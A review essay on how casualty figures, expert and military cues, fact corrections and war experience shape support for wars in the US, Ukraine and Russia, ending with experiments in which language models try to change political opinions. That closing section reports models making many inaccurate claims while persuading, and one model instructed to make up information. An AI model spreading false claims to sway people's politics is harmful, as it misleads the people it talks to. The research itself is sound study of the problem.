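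| Evidence | Most likely form of resistance | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gaines and colleagues, panel studies | Explaining away | Beliefs were similar across parties, but interpretations were not |
| *Following the Party in Time of War?*, experiment | Little weight | Partisans responded to casualties once they saw their party as split |
| Howell and Kriner, speeches and polls | Explaining away or little weight | Republican support hardly fell as deaths rose, though Republicans knew the toll about as well as independents in later polls |
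| Gelpi and colleagues, ladder of deaths | Little weight when people expect success | Everyone heard the same toll, and the question stated the further losses |

Outright rejection seems to be the least common of the three responses to American military deaths, since neither party had much reason to dispute the Pentagon's count. It is probably more common for civilian deaths, where the figures conflict, and for claims about progress. But people don't reject all such information. The graph of falling attacks in Iraq, for example, made supporters of withdrawal more accurate. Berinsky's 2004 experiment can't distinguish among the three responses.

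People who seem to reject a fact may also be answering insincerely, as some may have done when asked about petrol prices. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013) tested for this in questions about the economy by offering some respondents money for correct answers and telling others that accuracy was important. If partisans answer more accurately when they have a reason to, some of them must have known the truth or been able to work it out. A pollster could do the same with a war's death toll, then ask separately whether people think the toll is high and whether it changes their view of the war.

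The three forms of resistance call for different information. A more trusted source might persuade people who reject a figure. People who explain it away might respond to a fair comparison, such as one with the losses officials predicted before the war. Evidence about whether the war is succeeding is likely to matter more than a trusted source or a fair comparison to people who believe the toll and regret it but still expect to win.

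## Assessments by experts, generals and inspectors

Generals, scholars and weapons inspectors can tell the public whether they think a war is necessary or likely to succeed, which a death toll alone doesn't show. People may trust them more than they trust politicians.

In June 2006, Adam Berinsky ran an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in South Korea. According to Guisinger and Saunders, the parties' positions were important in determining support, while information about casualties had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that casualty figures alone have little effect on support. But the Iraq war was going badly at the time, and Republicans and Democrats were far apart whatever they read, so the figures might have more effect in calmer times.

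### Experts with and without a party

Guisinger and Saunders tested whether experts could persuade people across party lines. In 2012 they ran nine experiments, each about a different foreign policy issue, on a sample of 2,000 Americans. One group read only a short description of the issue. Three other groups also read an expert view, attributed in one group to experts with no stated party, in another to Democratic experts and in the third to Republican experts.

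The table shows results for two questions about using force and, for contrast, one about trade. It gives the share of people who agreed with the expert view without having read it, then the change in percentage points among those who read it. Asterisks mark changes very unlikely to be due to chance.

| Expert view | Respondents | Agree without reading it | Experts with no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
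|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't bomb Iran's nuclear programme | Democrats | 60% | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| | Republicans | 22% | +5 | +3 | +6 |
| Intervene in Syria | Democrats | 13% | +9* | +5 | +1 |
| | Republicans | 20% | +1 | +2 | +7 |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | Democrats | 13% | +23* | +16* | +12* |
| | Republicans | 8% | +16* | +18* | +20* |

On China's currency, every version persuaded members of both parties, even when the experts came from the other party. Few people in either party had agreed with the experts beforehand, and the two parties held similar views. Guisinger and Saunders argue that expert information works well under these conditions, but they expect people to listen only to experts from their own party once an issue divides the parties.

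The Iran results partly fit this argument. Republican experts lowered Republican support for an air strike on Iran by 14 points, from 58%, and no other experts had a clear effect. But Republican opposition rose by only 6 points, while the share of Republicans who said they didn't know rose by 8, so the experts made some Republicans less sure about the strike without convincing them that it was wrong.

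Syria fits less well. Only one version clearly raised agreement, and only among Democrats, although both parties opposed intervening and expert views should therefore have worked about as well as they did on China's currency. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment in August and September 2013, when the United States seemed close to bombing Syria over a chemical attack, and found effects near zero. They suggest that people were weary of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. These are only two questions, but on both, experts influenced opinions about using force less than they influenced opinions about a trade dispute.

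No participants read the same arguments without an expert's name attached, so the study can't show how much the experts' standing mattered. The large shifts in opinion on China's currency may have come from the arguments alone.

### Senior officers

American officers are supposed to stay out of politics, which could give their views weight with both parties. For *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) surveyed 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012 about real and hypothetical uses of force. Some respondents read that military leaders favoured the action, others read that they opposed it, and the rest read nothing about the military's view. Military opposition lowered support by an average of 7 points, while military backing raised it by 3, according to *Which Military Opinions to Listen To*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings.

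A 7-point drop is large compared with the effect of casualty figures. According to Bahador and Walker's curve for Iraq, the death toll would have to rise to about two and a half times its previous level to lower support that much, and the curve probably overstates the effect of deaths.

In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) also found that generals' opposition affected public support more than their endorsement did. Their experiments included nearly 12,000 interviews. People may assume that generals support the operations they are asked to carry out, so they learn little from an endorsement and are more surprised by opposition. Howell and Kriner made a similar argument about politicians who criticise a president from their own party.

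The article also examines why generals' views matter. They seemed to work mainly by changing whether people saw the mission as legitimate, and less by changing whether people expected it to succeed. This is surprising because Feaver and Gelpi emphasize expected success, and people might be expected to treat a general as an authority on whether an operation will work. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the generals' views but not people's sense of legitimacy. Someone who has turned against a mission may call it illegitimate for that reason.

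Unlike those in the survey, generals also seldom all take the same position. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki raised concerns in the Senate about the number of troops for Iraq, and in 2007 General David Petraeus defended the surge. A president can usually find an officer to endorse a war, but the experiments suggest that one prominent critic could reduce support more than one supporter could raise it.

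*Do Soldiers Get a Say*, a study of France, Israel, Britain and the United States, found that support for an operation also depended on whether people believed the soldiers themselves favoured it. According to the article, this is because people care whether soldiers have consented to the danger and think willing soldiers fight better. If so, a death toll might reduce support more when people think the soldiers never wanted to go.

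### A consensus of scholars

The closest experiment on scholarly consensus is about a treaty rather than a war. *Epistemic Communities and Public Support for the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (Maliniak, Parajon and Powers, 2021) showed Americans the results of an invented survey of scholars. Versions of the survey differed in the scholars' field (climate science, international relations or international economics) and in whether the scholars overwhelmingly supported American membership of the agreement, overwhelmingly opposed it or were split.

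As with generals, the scholars' opposition affected public support more than their endorsement did. Support was lowest among people who read that the scholars opposed the agreement, and reading that the scholars were split also lowered it. Reading that they backed the agreement had a small effect that could be zero. Climate scientists influenced people more consistently than international relations scholars did. The public might give international relations scholars more weight on a war, which is closer to their expertise, but the experiment can't show that.

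Before the invasion of Iraq, scholars held a real consensus that researchers could have used in such an experiment. In September 2002, 33 prominent scholars signed an advertisement in the *New York Times* arguing that war with Iraq was not in America's interest. *International Relations Scholars, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Iraq War* (Long, Maliniak and colleagues, 2013) reports that in a 2004 survey of American international relations scholars, 78% said they had opposed the decision to go to war and 15% said they had supported it. In March 2003, by contrast, more than 70% of the public favoured military action.

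Some scholars may have misremembered their earlier views once the occupation ran into trouble. They also leaned left, although Long and colleagues found that ideology explained only part of the gap with the public. Even allowing for both problems, a large majority of scholars who study war probably thought the war was a mistake.

The public had little chance to learn this, because major newspapers' opinion pages gave pro-war arguments more space than their support among scholars justified. *International Relations Scholars, the Media, and the Dilemma of Consensus* (Entringer García Blanes, Gillooly and colleagues, 2025) used a 2019 survey of more than 1,000 foreign policy journalists and found that journalists generally seek out too many dissenters when scholars overwhelmingly favour one position. Readers may then think the experts are split, and in the Paris experiment a split lowered support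 less than united opposition did.

### Beliefs about the reasons for war

Inspectors can tell the public whether a government's reasons for going to war were true. The Bush administration argued that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction and helping al-Qaeda. After the invasion, American forces did not find such weapons or clear evidence of close cooperation with al-Qaeda, but many Americans thought they had.

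In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) studied these beliefs in polls from the summer of 2003. They also asked respondents whether most people in the world favoured the American decision to go to war. Surveys in dozens of countries showed that most did not. Supporting the war here means saying that going to war was "the best thing to do".

| False belief | Share who held it | Support for the war among them | Support among people with the correct belief |
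|---|---|---|---|
| The United States has found clear evidence that Saddam Hussein worked closely with al-Qaeda | 48% | 67% | 29% |
| The United States has found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq | 22% | 73% | 41% |
| Most people in the world favoured the war | 25% | 77% | 28% |

Among the 1,362 people who answered all three questions, support rose from 23% of those with none of these beliefs to 86% of those with all three. The differences are much larger than any in the casualty experiments. After Kull and colleagues adjusted for party, voting intentions, education and other characteristics, people with at least one false belief still had 4.3 times the odds of supporting the war. Even with this adjustment, the results don't show that the beliefs caused support, because people who already backed the war may have assumed that the evidence had turned up.

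The figures give a rough upper limit on how much correcting these beliefs could have lowered support for the war. If the belief about weapons caused the whole 32-point difference in support, convincing the 22% who held it that they were wrong would have lowered national support by about 7 points. The same calculation gives 18 points for the more common belief about al-Qaeda. The true effects would almost certainly have been smaller, since many of these people also had other reasons to support the war, including loyalty to Bush.

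Among people who relied mainly on Fox News, 80% held at least one of the false beliefs, compared with 47% of those who relied on newspapers and magazines and 23% of those who relied on public broadcasters. People who followed the news closely were generally no less likely to hold false beliefs. Among Fox viewers, 42% of those who did not follow news of Iraq at all believed in the al-Qaeda evidence, compared with 80% of those who followed it very closely. People choose news outlets that suit them, so the outlets may not have caused all of these differences.

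### The inspectors' report on Iraq's weapons

In October 2004 the CIA released a report by its adviser Charles Duelfer, which concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded and no active programme to produce them. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested whether this finding changed people's beliefs.

In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story quoting a speech in which Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some versions also summarised Duelfer's conclusions. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Hussein had hidden or got rid of the weapons before American troops reached them.

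Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who did not see the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who did. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens a false belief. They suggest that people who mentally argue against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their original view.

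The result attracted a great deal of attention, but the gap would have disappeared if about five conservatives in one group had answered differently. The wording of the statement also makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who accepted that inspectors had found nothing could still agree with the statement because they thought Hussein had hidden the weapons. Gaines and colleagues classed this idea as an interpretation of the fact rather than a denial of it. On that reading, the conservatives may have been explaining the report away.

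Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in the spring of 2006 with 197 students and a simpler statement that did not mention hiding or destroying weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons. It seemed to fail only among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight right-of-centre students had given that answer.

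The second experiment attributed the story to the *New York Times* for some students and to Fox News for others. This made no detectable difference to how the correction worked. Both versions cited the same CIA report, and Nyhan and Reifler suggest that readers may have paid more attention to the people and reports in the story than to the outlet.

### Later tests of backfire

Larger studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that people who read evidence against their views did not become more attached to them.

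Nyhan himself concluded in 2021 that backfire effects are extremely rare. He argued that false beliefs persist mainly because the effect of a correction fades and because politicians and news outlets keep repeating claims their audiences find more congenial. A government or newspaper that publishes an inspector's findings is therefore unlikely to strengthen false beliefs, but it may have to publish the findings more than once.

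### Changing a belief without changing an opinion

Most of this research measured people's belief in facts rather than their support for policies. Studies that did measure policy opinions got mixed results, according to Nyhan and Reifler's review. Martin Gilens changed Americans' opinions on crime and foreign aid by giving them relevant facts. John Sides and Jack Citrin corrected people's beliefs about the number of immigrants in the United States, but this had little effect on their attitudes to immigration.

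Correcting people's beliefs can also leave their opinion of a politician unchanged. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people a correction of a misleading claim Donald Trump had made about crime. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they didn't like him any less.

In Nyhan and Reifler's second Iraq experiment, some conservatives may likewise have given up their belief in the weapons but kept their opinion of the war. Among conservatives who had not read the correction, those who believed in the weapons were more likely to say that Bush "did the right thing" by invading, with a correlation of 0.54. Among those who had read it, the correlation was only 0.10. The difference is consistent with this explanation, though the groups were small.

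Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives may have changed their reasons for supporting the war, as the Bush administration did when it stopped emphasising the weapons. The Duelfer report undermined the weapons rationale, but from the start many Americans had another reason to support the war. In a March 2003 poll cited by Long and colleagues, 87% said that destroying Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction was worth going to war over, and 81% said the same about freeing Iraqis from Saddam Hussein's rule.

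## Publics in and around the war in Ukraine

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns Americans and their allies judging wars far from home. Ukrainians are fighting on their own land, and many have seen the costs for themselves. Russians live under a government that hides its losses and punishes critics of the war. Either difference could change how people respond to a death toll.

### What Ukrainians would give up to save lives

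In July 2022, Dill and colleagues asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between strategies for fighting Russia. They repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025, by which time about 80,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 12,000 civilians had died. The table shows how the strategies in the repeat differed. Half the respondents saw the three-month figures, which came from the original experiment, and half saw the one-year figures.

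| Feature in the repeat | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory recognised as Russian | None | Crimea | Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk |
| Political outcome | Full autonomy, free to join the EU and NATO | Neutrality, without the EU or NATO | Russian-controlled government in Kyiv |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Military deaths over three months | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
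| Military deaths over one year | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Nuclear risk over three months | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Nuclear risk over one year | 5% | 10% | 45% |

Political control mattered most to respondents in both years. The next table shows how Dill and colleagues found that opinion had changed.

| Result | July 2022 | December 2024–January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on the chance that people chose a strategy | −36 points | −31 points |
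| Effect of ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| Kept all territory when no strategy involved a Russian-controlled government | 72% | 65% |

Even the highest death tolls and nuclear risks had less effect than ceding all three regions. People could have weighed the deaths and decided that independence was worth more, so this result alone doesn't show that they refused to trade territory or autonomy for lives.

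Two other results are better evidence of refusal. Deaths put people off about as much whether the outcome was good or bad, which doesn't fit the idea that they were weighing costs against benefits. People also placed importance on reducing costs, including deaths, when two strategies had the same territorial and political outcome, but when the outcomes differed, each cost changed their choices by less than 6 points.

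Still, "at any cost" slightly overstates the data. Almost a quarter of respondents did not reject a Russian-controlled government when they could. Some may have answered carelessly, but others may have accepted it to save lives. Insistence on keeping all territory also weakened, mostly because people had become more concerned about military deaths and nuclear escalation, so some were apparently more willing to give up territory to limit deaths and the risk of escalation.

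The one-year projections had much higher military death tolls than the three-month ones, but the tolls had no greater effect. Dill and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result did not depend on costs that were too low. The survey's wording could also explain it. Each toll was described as about half, the same as or twice an earlier toll. The three-month version used the toll from the war's first three months, and the one-year version used the toll for the whole war since the invasion. The one-year tolls were nearly seven times as high, but the comparisons were the same, so respondents who relied on the comparisons would have reacted equally to 24,000 deaths and 160,000.

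### Exposure to violence

Ukrainians can learn about the war's costs from their own experience, without depending on published figures. Dill and colleagues cite a poll in which 90% reported at least one stressful experience related to the war. People more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions, but no more sensitive to the deaths and nuclear risks in the experiment.

*Red lines versus negotiables* (Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of violence more directly, by interviewing 1,729 Ukrainians online twice in July 2022, two weeks apart. People whose exposure to violence had increased between the interviews became more open to some concessions, including a smaller army and giving up on EU membership. Seeing wounded people and hearing gunfire had the clearest effects. The researchers compared each person's two sets of answers, so lasting differences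 between people can't explain the result.

Over a longer period, however, the team found that Ukrainians' support for a peace deal fell from around 60% in July 2022 to about 50% in May 2023. Under the deal, the violence would stop, and Russia would withdraw to the lines of February 23, 2022 and recognise Ukraine as a legitimate, independent country. The fall was linked to the loss of friends or relatives.

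The researchers then added one randomly chosen condition to the deal. Recognising Crimea as Russian and renouncing EU membership both lowered support for it a lot. In 2022, people objected least to letting residents of the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk vote on whether to join Russia. By 2023, that condition also lowered support more than it had in 2022.

This hardening may differ from the softening that Dill and colleagues found because the two teams measured change over different periods. Between July 2022 and May 2023, Ukraine retook large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson. By the end of 2024, the front had barely moved for two years, and the share of Ukrainians who believed their country would win had fallen from 97% at the start of the invasion to 88%. Getmansky and colleagues also link optimism about the war to opposition to a deal. Expected success may therefore matter in Ukraine,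 as Gelpi and colleagues argued it did for Americans during the Iraq war, even if most Ukrainians won't trade independence for fewer deaths.

### Local deaths in Russia

Russia's defence ministry last published a death toll in September 2022, when it reported 5,937 deaths (Eckel, *New Mortality Report Shows Russian War Deaths In Ukraine Exceed 71,000*). By February 2026 journalists and volunteers had confirmed the names of 200,000 dead Russian soldiers (Mediazona, *Four years of war*, 2026), about 34 times the official figure.

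Many Russians also learn about the losses through people they know, though they may be unaware of the national toll. In a Levada Center poll from August 2025, 30% said that relatives, friends or acquaintances had died in the war (Meduza's *Nearly one in three Russians say they know someone killed fighting*).

Studies of democracies found that local deaths reduce support for a war. Duvanova, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Zadorozhna (2023), in *Can Black Tulips stop Russia again?*, looked for a similar effect in Russia. They collected soldiers' obituaries from the country's most popular social network and compared them with political protests in each region. Obituaries were associated with protests when the soldiers had Slavic names, but not when their names sounded non-Russian, even in those soldiers' home regions.

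Duvanova and colleagues speculate that this difference reflects a government policy of exploiting ethnic nationalism. Another working paper, *The Domestic Political Economy of War*, reports that battlefield deaths fall disproportionately on regions with fewer ethnic Russians, while support for President Putin rose most in regions with more of them. If both findings are right, deaths have been concentrated in the places where they do the government the least political damage.

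The obituary study can't establish that deaths caused the protests, because something else, such as the mobilisation of September 2022, could have increased both. Protesters are also a small and unusual group in a country where protest is dangerous, so most people's opinions could have changed without any protest, or stayed the same despite the protests.

Reacting on social media is less dangerous. Zabolotskiy and Fomichev's *Cargo 200* (the Russian military code for dead soldiers) analysed more than 20 million posts from 36,000 local groups. After a report that a local soldier had died, people interacted less with posts about the authorities. The drop lasted, unlike the effect of local deaths on American survey answers, and it grew as the war went on.

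Interaction with patriotic and military posts rose for a while, mainly because people responded to posts about the war and the soldiers killed in it. The effects were stronger where the group's administrators published obituaries, which suggests that people were reacting to the news and not just to private grief. But someone who stops clicking on a governor's posts may be angry, bored or frightened, and a "like" on a post about a dead neighbour could express sympathy as easily as support for the war.

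### A toll borrowed from Afghanistan

In Russia, researchers can't easily run experiments on the war's death toll because people risk prosecution for spreading what the state calls false information about the army. Bogatyrev's *Do Wartime Casualties Affect Support for the Autocrat?* describes an experiment that avoids stating a toll for Ukraine. It was part of the 2024 Russian Election Study, a survey of about 1,600 adults.

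Everyone in the experiment read that Russia had about as many soldiers in Ukraine as the Soviet Union had had in Afghanistan. Some people, chosen at random, also read about Soviet casualties there, so they could estimate for themselves what a force of that size might be losing. The survey was still collecting responses when Bogatyrev described it in December 2024, and he reported no results.

Both groups in Bogatyrev's experiment read about the war, so a reminder of it can't explain a difference between them. This is an advantage over mentioning the war to only one group, because a reminder alone can change people's views. Zakharov and Chapkovski (2023), in *The effect of war on redistribution preferences*, changed the order of questions in a survey of 3,920 Russians so that some were reminded of the war first. Among people who favoured the war, the reminder increased support for redistribution,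 partly by increasing trust in the government.

The main difficulty is that the toll borrowed from Afghanistan is much too low. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died there, while Russian deaths in Ukraine had passed 71,000 by mid-2024, according to the report that Eckel describes. Russians who suspected that tens of thousands had died might find the comparison reassuring, and their reaction could offset an effect on other people in the average. The experiment also measures support for Putin, which can differ from support for the war.

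### Answers given under fear

Even a well-designed experiment will miss a change in opinion that people hide. Someone who turns against the war after learning the death toll may still tell a pollster that they support it, and the information will then appear to have had no effect.

In April 2022 Chapkovski and Schaub used a list experiment to estimate how many Russians were hiding their views. They recruited 3,000 people through Toloka, a Russian website that pays people for small online tasks. Half, chosen at random, saw a list of three policies:

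- monthly payments to poor families
- legal same-sex marriage
- state measures to prevent abortion

Half the respondents saw a list of items, and the other half saw the same list with "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine" added. Everyone said how many items they supported, but not which ones.

The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates support for the added item. In an invented example, people with the short list support 1.50 items on average and people with the long list support 2.03. The difference of 0.53 means that an estimated 53% support the army's actions, although nobody can tell which individuals do.

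The researchers then asked people with the short list directly whether they supported the army's actions. The table compares the two methods.

| Respondents | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68% | 53% |
| The half less willing to take risks | 66% | 46% |
| Everyone, weighted by gender, age and education | 71% | 61% |

The method made little difference among the half more willing to take risks. We would expect this if fear explains the gap, but the researchers measured general caution, not fear of the state. In a later experiment, 87% of people who got most of their news from television supported the war when asked directly, a much higher share than among other people. When support was measured with the lists, it was about equal in the two groups. Chapkovski and Schaub think some people were giving the answer that seemed socially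 acceptable.

The lists don't remove all the risk, because anyone who supports every item, or none, reveals their view of the war by giving the total. A careful opponent of the war might therefore add one to the count, in which case true support would be lower than 53%. The sample's bias probably has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low, since Toloka's users are younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general. In a later published version with different data, the gap was about 10 points.

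CSIS's July 2026 commentary *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home* argues that hidden opposition is unlikely to exceed several percentage points and that Russian polls are reliable guides to trends. The list experiment suggests more hidden opposition, but even a 15-point gap between stated and private support would not distort a trend if it stayed the same size. If fear grows along with the losses, however, stated support could hold steady while private support falls.

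### Supporting the army and wanting talks

Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster that the government has labelled a foreign agent, found that 71% of Russians supported the actions of the armed forces in November 2026 and 21% did not (*Конфликт с Украиной в ноябре 2026 года*, 2026). Since the invasion, support had ranged from 68% in February 2022 to 81% a month later, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project. American support for the Iraq war fell steeply as deaths rose, but 200,000 confirmed deaths have had no comparable effect on stated support in Russia.

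Fear is only one reason to be cautious about that comparison. The Levada question is about the army, and Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that people often explained their support by saying "These are our boys". A person can support soldiers and want the war to end. In November 2026 a record 68% wanted peace talks, up 9 points in three months, and 25% wanted to continue fighting. Since 71% also supported the army's actions, at least 39% of respondents must have both supported those actions and wanted peace talks.

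Many Russians who want peace talks don't support concessions to Ukraine. In Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в июле 2026 года* (2026), nearly two thirds favoured talks, but only about a quarter supported concessions to Ukraine and the West, and more than half supported heavier strikes. CSIS cites surveys by another pollster, ExtremeScan, in which roughly two thirds favoured a ceasefire through mutual concessions. The word "mutual" may explain much of the difference between the two pollsters' results, because only about 18% supported returning occupied territory.

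Even Russians who know about the deaths may not hold their government responsible. In a Levada poll reported in November 2026, only 6% held Russia responsible for the casualties and destruction in Ukraine (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Only 6% of Russians blame Moscow for devastation in Ukraine*, 2026), while 65% blamed the United States and NATO (Mukhina, *Poll shows 65% of Russians blame US and NATO for deaths*, 2026). People who think NATO is killing Russians could see a higher toll as a reason to keep fighting. Some respondents may have thought it unwise to blame Russia.

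### Costs that Russians feel themselves

CSIS argues that economic hardship has changed Russian opinion more than military setbacks have. A wave of Ukrainian drone strikes in the spring of 2026 appears to have increased support for the war at first. But in the border regions, people who had personally experienced disruptions such as curfews or shortages of food and medicine were about 1.5 times as likely to support withdrawal and negotiations.

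The commentary divides most of the war's supporters into two groups. Hawks, about 15% of the public, want tougher action, while loyalists, about 35–40%, mainly want to be left alone. An attack may make hawks more supportive and loyalists less so, which would leave average support almost unchanged. Fuel shortages caused by strikes on refineries affect both groups, but CSIS expects loyalists to blame the war sooner. Drivers have shared real-time maps of which filling stations have petrol, so they can see that the shortages are widespread without relying on the state or foreign media.

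CSIS supports its claim about the economy with surveys in which better-off and more optimistic Russians were more likely to back the war. The same pattern could arise if supporters of the war describe the economy more favourably, as American supporters of the Iran war did when asked about petrol prices. The autumn rise in support for talks fits CSIS's argument better than the slow growth in support for the army that Levada found.

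### Backing Ukraine from abroad

People in countries that help Ukraine also face costs, mostly financial. Research has found that greater worry about the cost of living reduces Europeans' support for military and financial aid and for sanctions against Russia. The effect is stronger in countries where people don't see Russia as an immediate threat, perhaps because people who feel threatened regard aid as part of their own defence.

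The same worries did not reduce support for accepting Ukrainian refugees. Support for aid even rose when Kraitzman and colleagues told Americans about harm to Ukrainian civilians. Accurate information about the war could therefore move Western opinion either way, depending on whether people learn more about Ukrainians' suffering or about what they themselves are paying.

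## Experiments in which AI systems argue from facts

If an AI system tells someone a war's death toll, they can object that the number is low compared with Vietnam and get a reply, which they can't do in a survey. These systems are language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, and they can answer and argue in conversation. Researchers have tested how much such conversations change political opinions, but rarely opinions about wars.

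Much of this work follows a 2024 paper in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had a language model discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that the dialogues were personalised and based on facts and reduced belief even among the most devoted believers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A shift of that size would leave the average participant less convinced than about two thirds of people who had no such conversation.

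Whether a conspiracy happened is a question of fact, but someone can know every fact about a war and still support it. Later experiments were about opinions on policies and politicians.

### Conversations about policies and candidates

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, including foreign policy and defence, and the models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

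Agreement with the model's position averaged 9.4 points higher than in the control group. Among people who had disagreed at first, the difference was 15.2 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning each participant to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. After about six minutes, Trump supporters had moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, sceptics moved by nearly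 15 points, as Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Most Americans probably had firmer opinions of Trump than of the psychedelics measure, which may explain why their opinions of him changed less. If so, a conversation about a war is likely to change more minds in the war's first weeks than in its fourth year.

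Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with highly motivated human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

| Who argued | Change in agreement compared with the control group |
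|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 points |

Without limits on length or speed, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI systems had to write as briefly and slowly as people do, they lost their whole advantage over the coached debaters.

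### More facts, lower accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Approaches that led models to make more fact-checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Petrova reports that Lin and colleagues found persuasion fell by more than half when the models could not use facts.

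The researchers randomly assigned the approaches but not the number of claims, so the 0.3 points may partly reflect other differences between the conversations. The coached debaters made 54% more claims than before, but this was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would have added about half a point, which is too little for the experiment to detect. The debaters' lack of a detectable gain in persuasiveness therefore doesn't contradict the estimate.

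The models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. They counted any claim that scored above 50 as accurate, which is a lenient standard. By that standard, 81% were accurate, but the share fell when they told the strongest models to argue from facts.

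| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other approaches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of accurate claims rose even though the percentage fell. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which at least 15 would have been accurate and at least 9 inaccurate. With other approaches it made fewer than 10, of which at most 8 would have been accurate and about 2 inaccurate. People told facts therefore received about twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones.

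The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both the British and the election studies, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models told to produce many facts probably make false claims because they run short of good ones.

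In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models in the election experiments spread "uneven inaccuracies" despite being told to be truthful. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that even a completely accurate argument can mislead by leaving things out.

### Arguments about aid to Ukraine

None of these experiments tested whether a conversation about a real war's death toll changes support for that war. The closest is a December 2024 experiment on American support for Ukraine, reported in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025).

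Walter asked 811 Americans how much the next administration should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). People who chose 4, keeping support at its current level, did not take part. The rest could chat with GPT-4o for six minutes. The model argued for the middle position with half of them, chosen at random.

Walter gave the model different facts for the two sides. It could tell people who wanted less aid that American aid came to about 0.35% of a year's economic output. It could tell people who wanted more that the United States had already provided about $175 billion and had a $2.59 trillion gap in infrastructure funding. Both descriptions of the cost came from published sources, but they counted different kinds of support over different periods. Someone who heard only the first would get a very different impression of how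 expensive the war was from someone who heard only the second.

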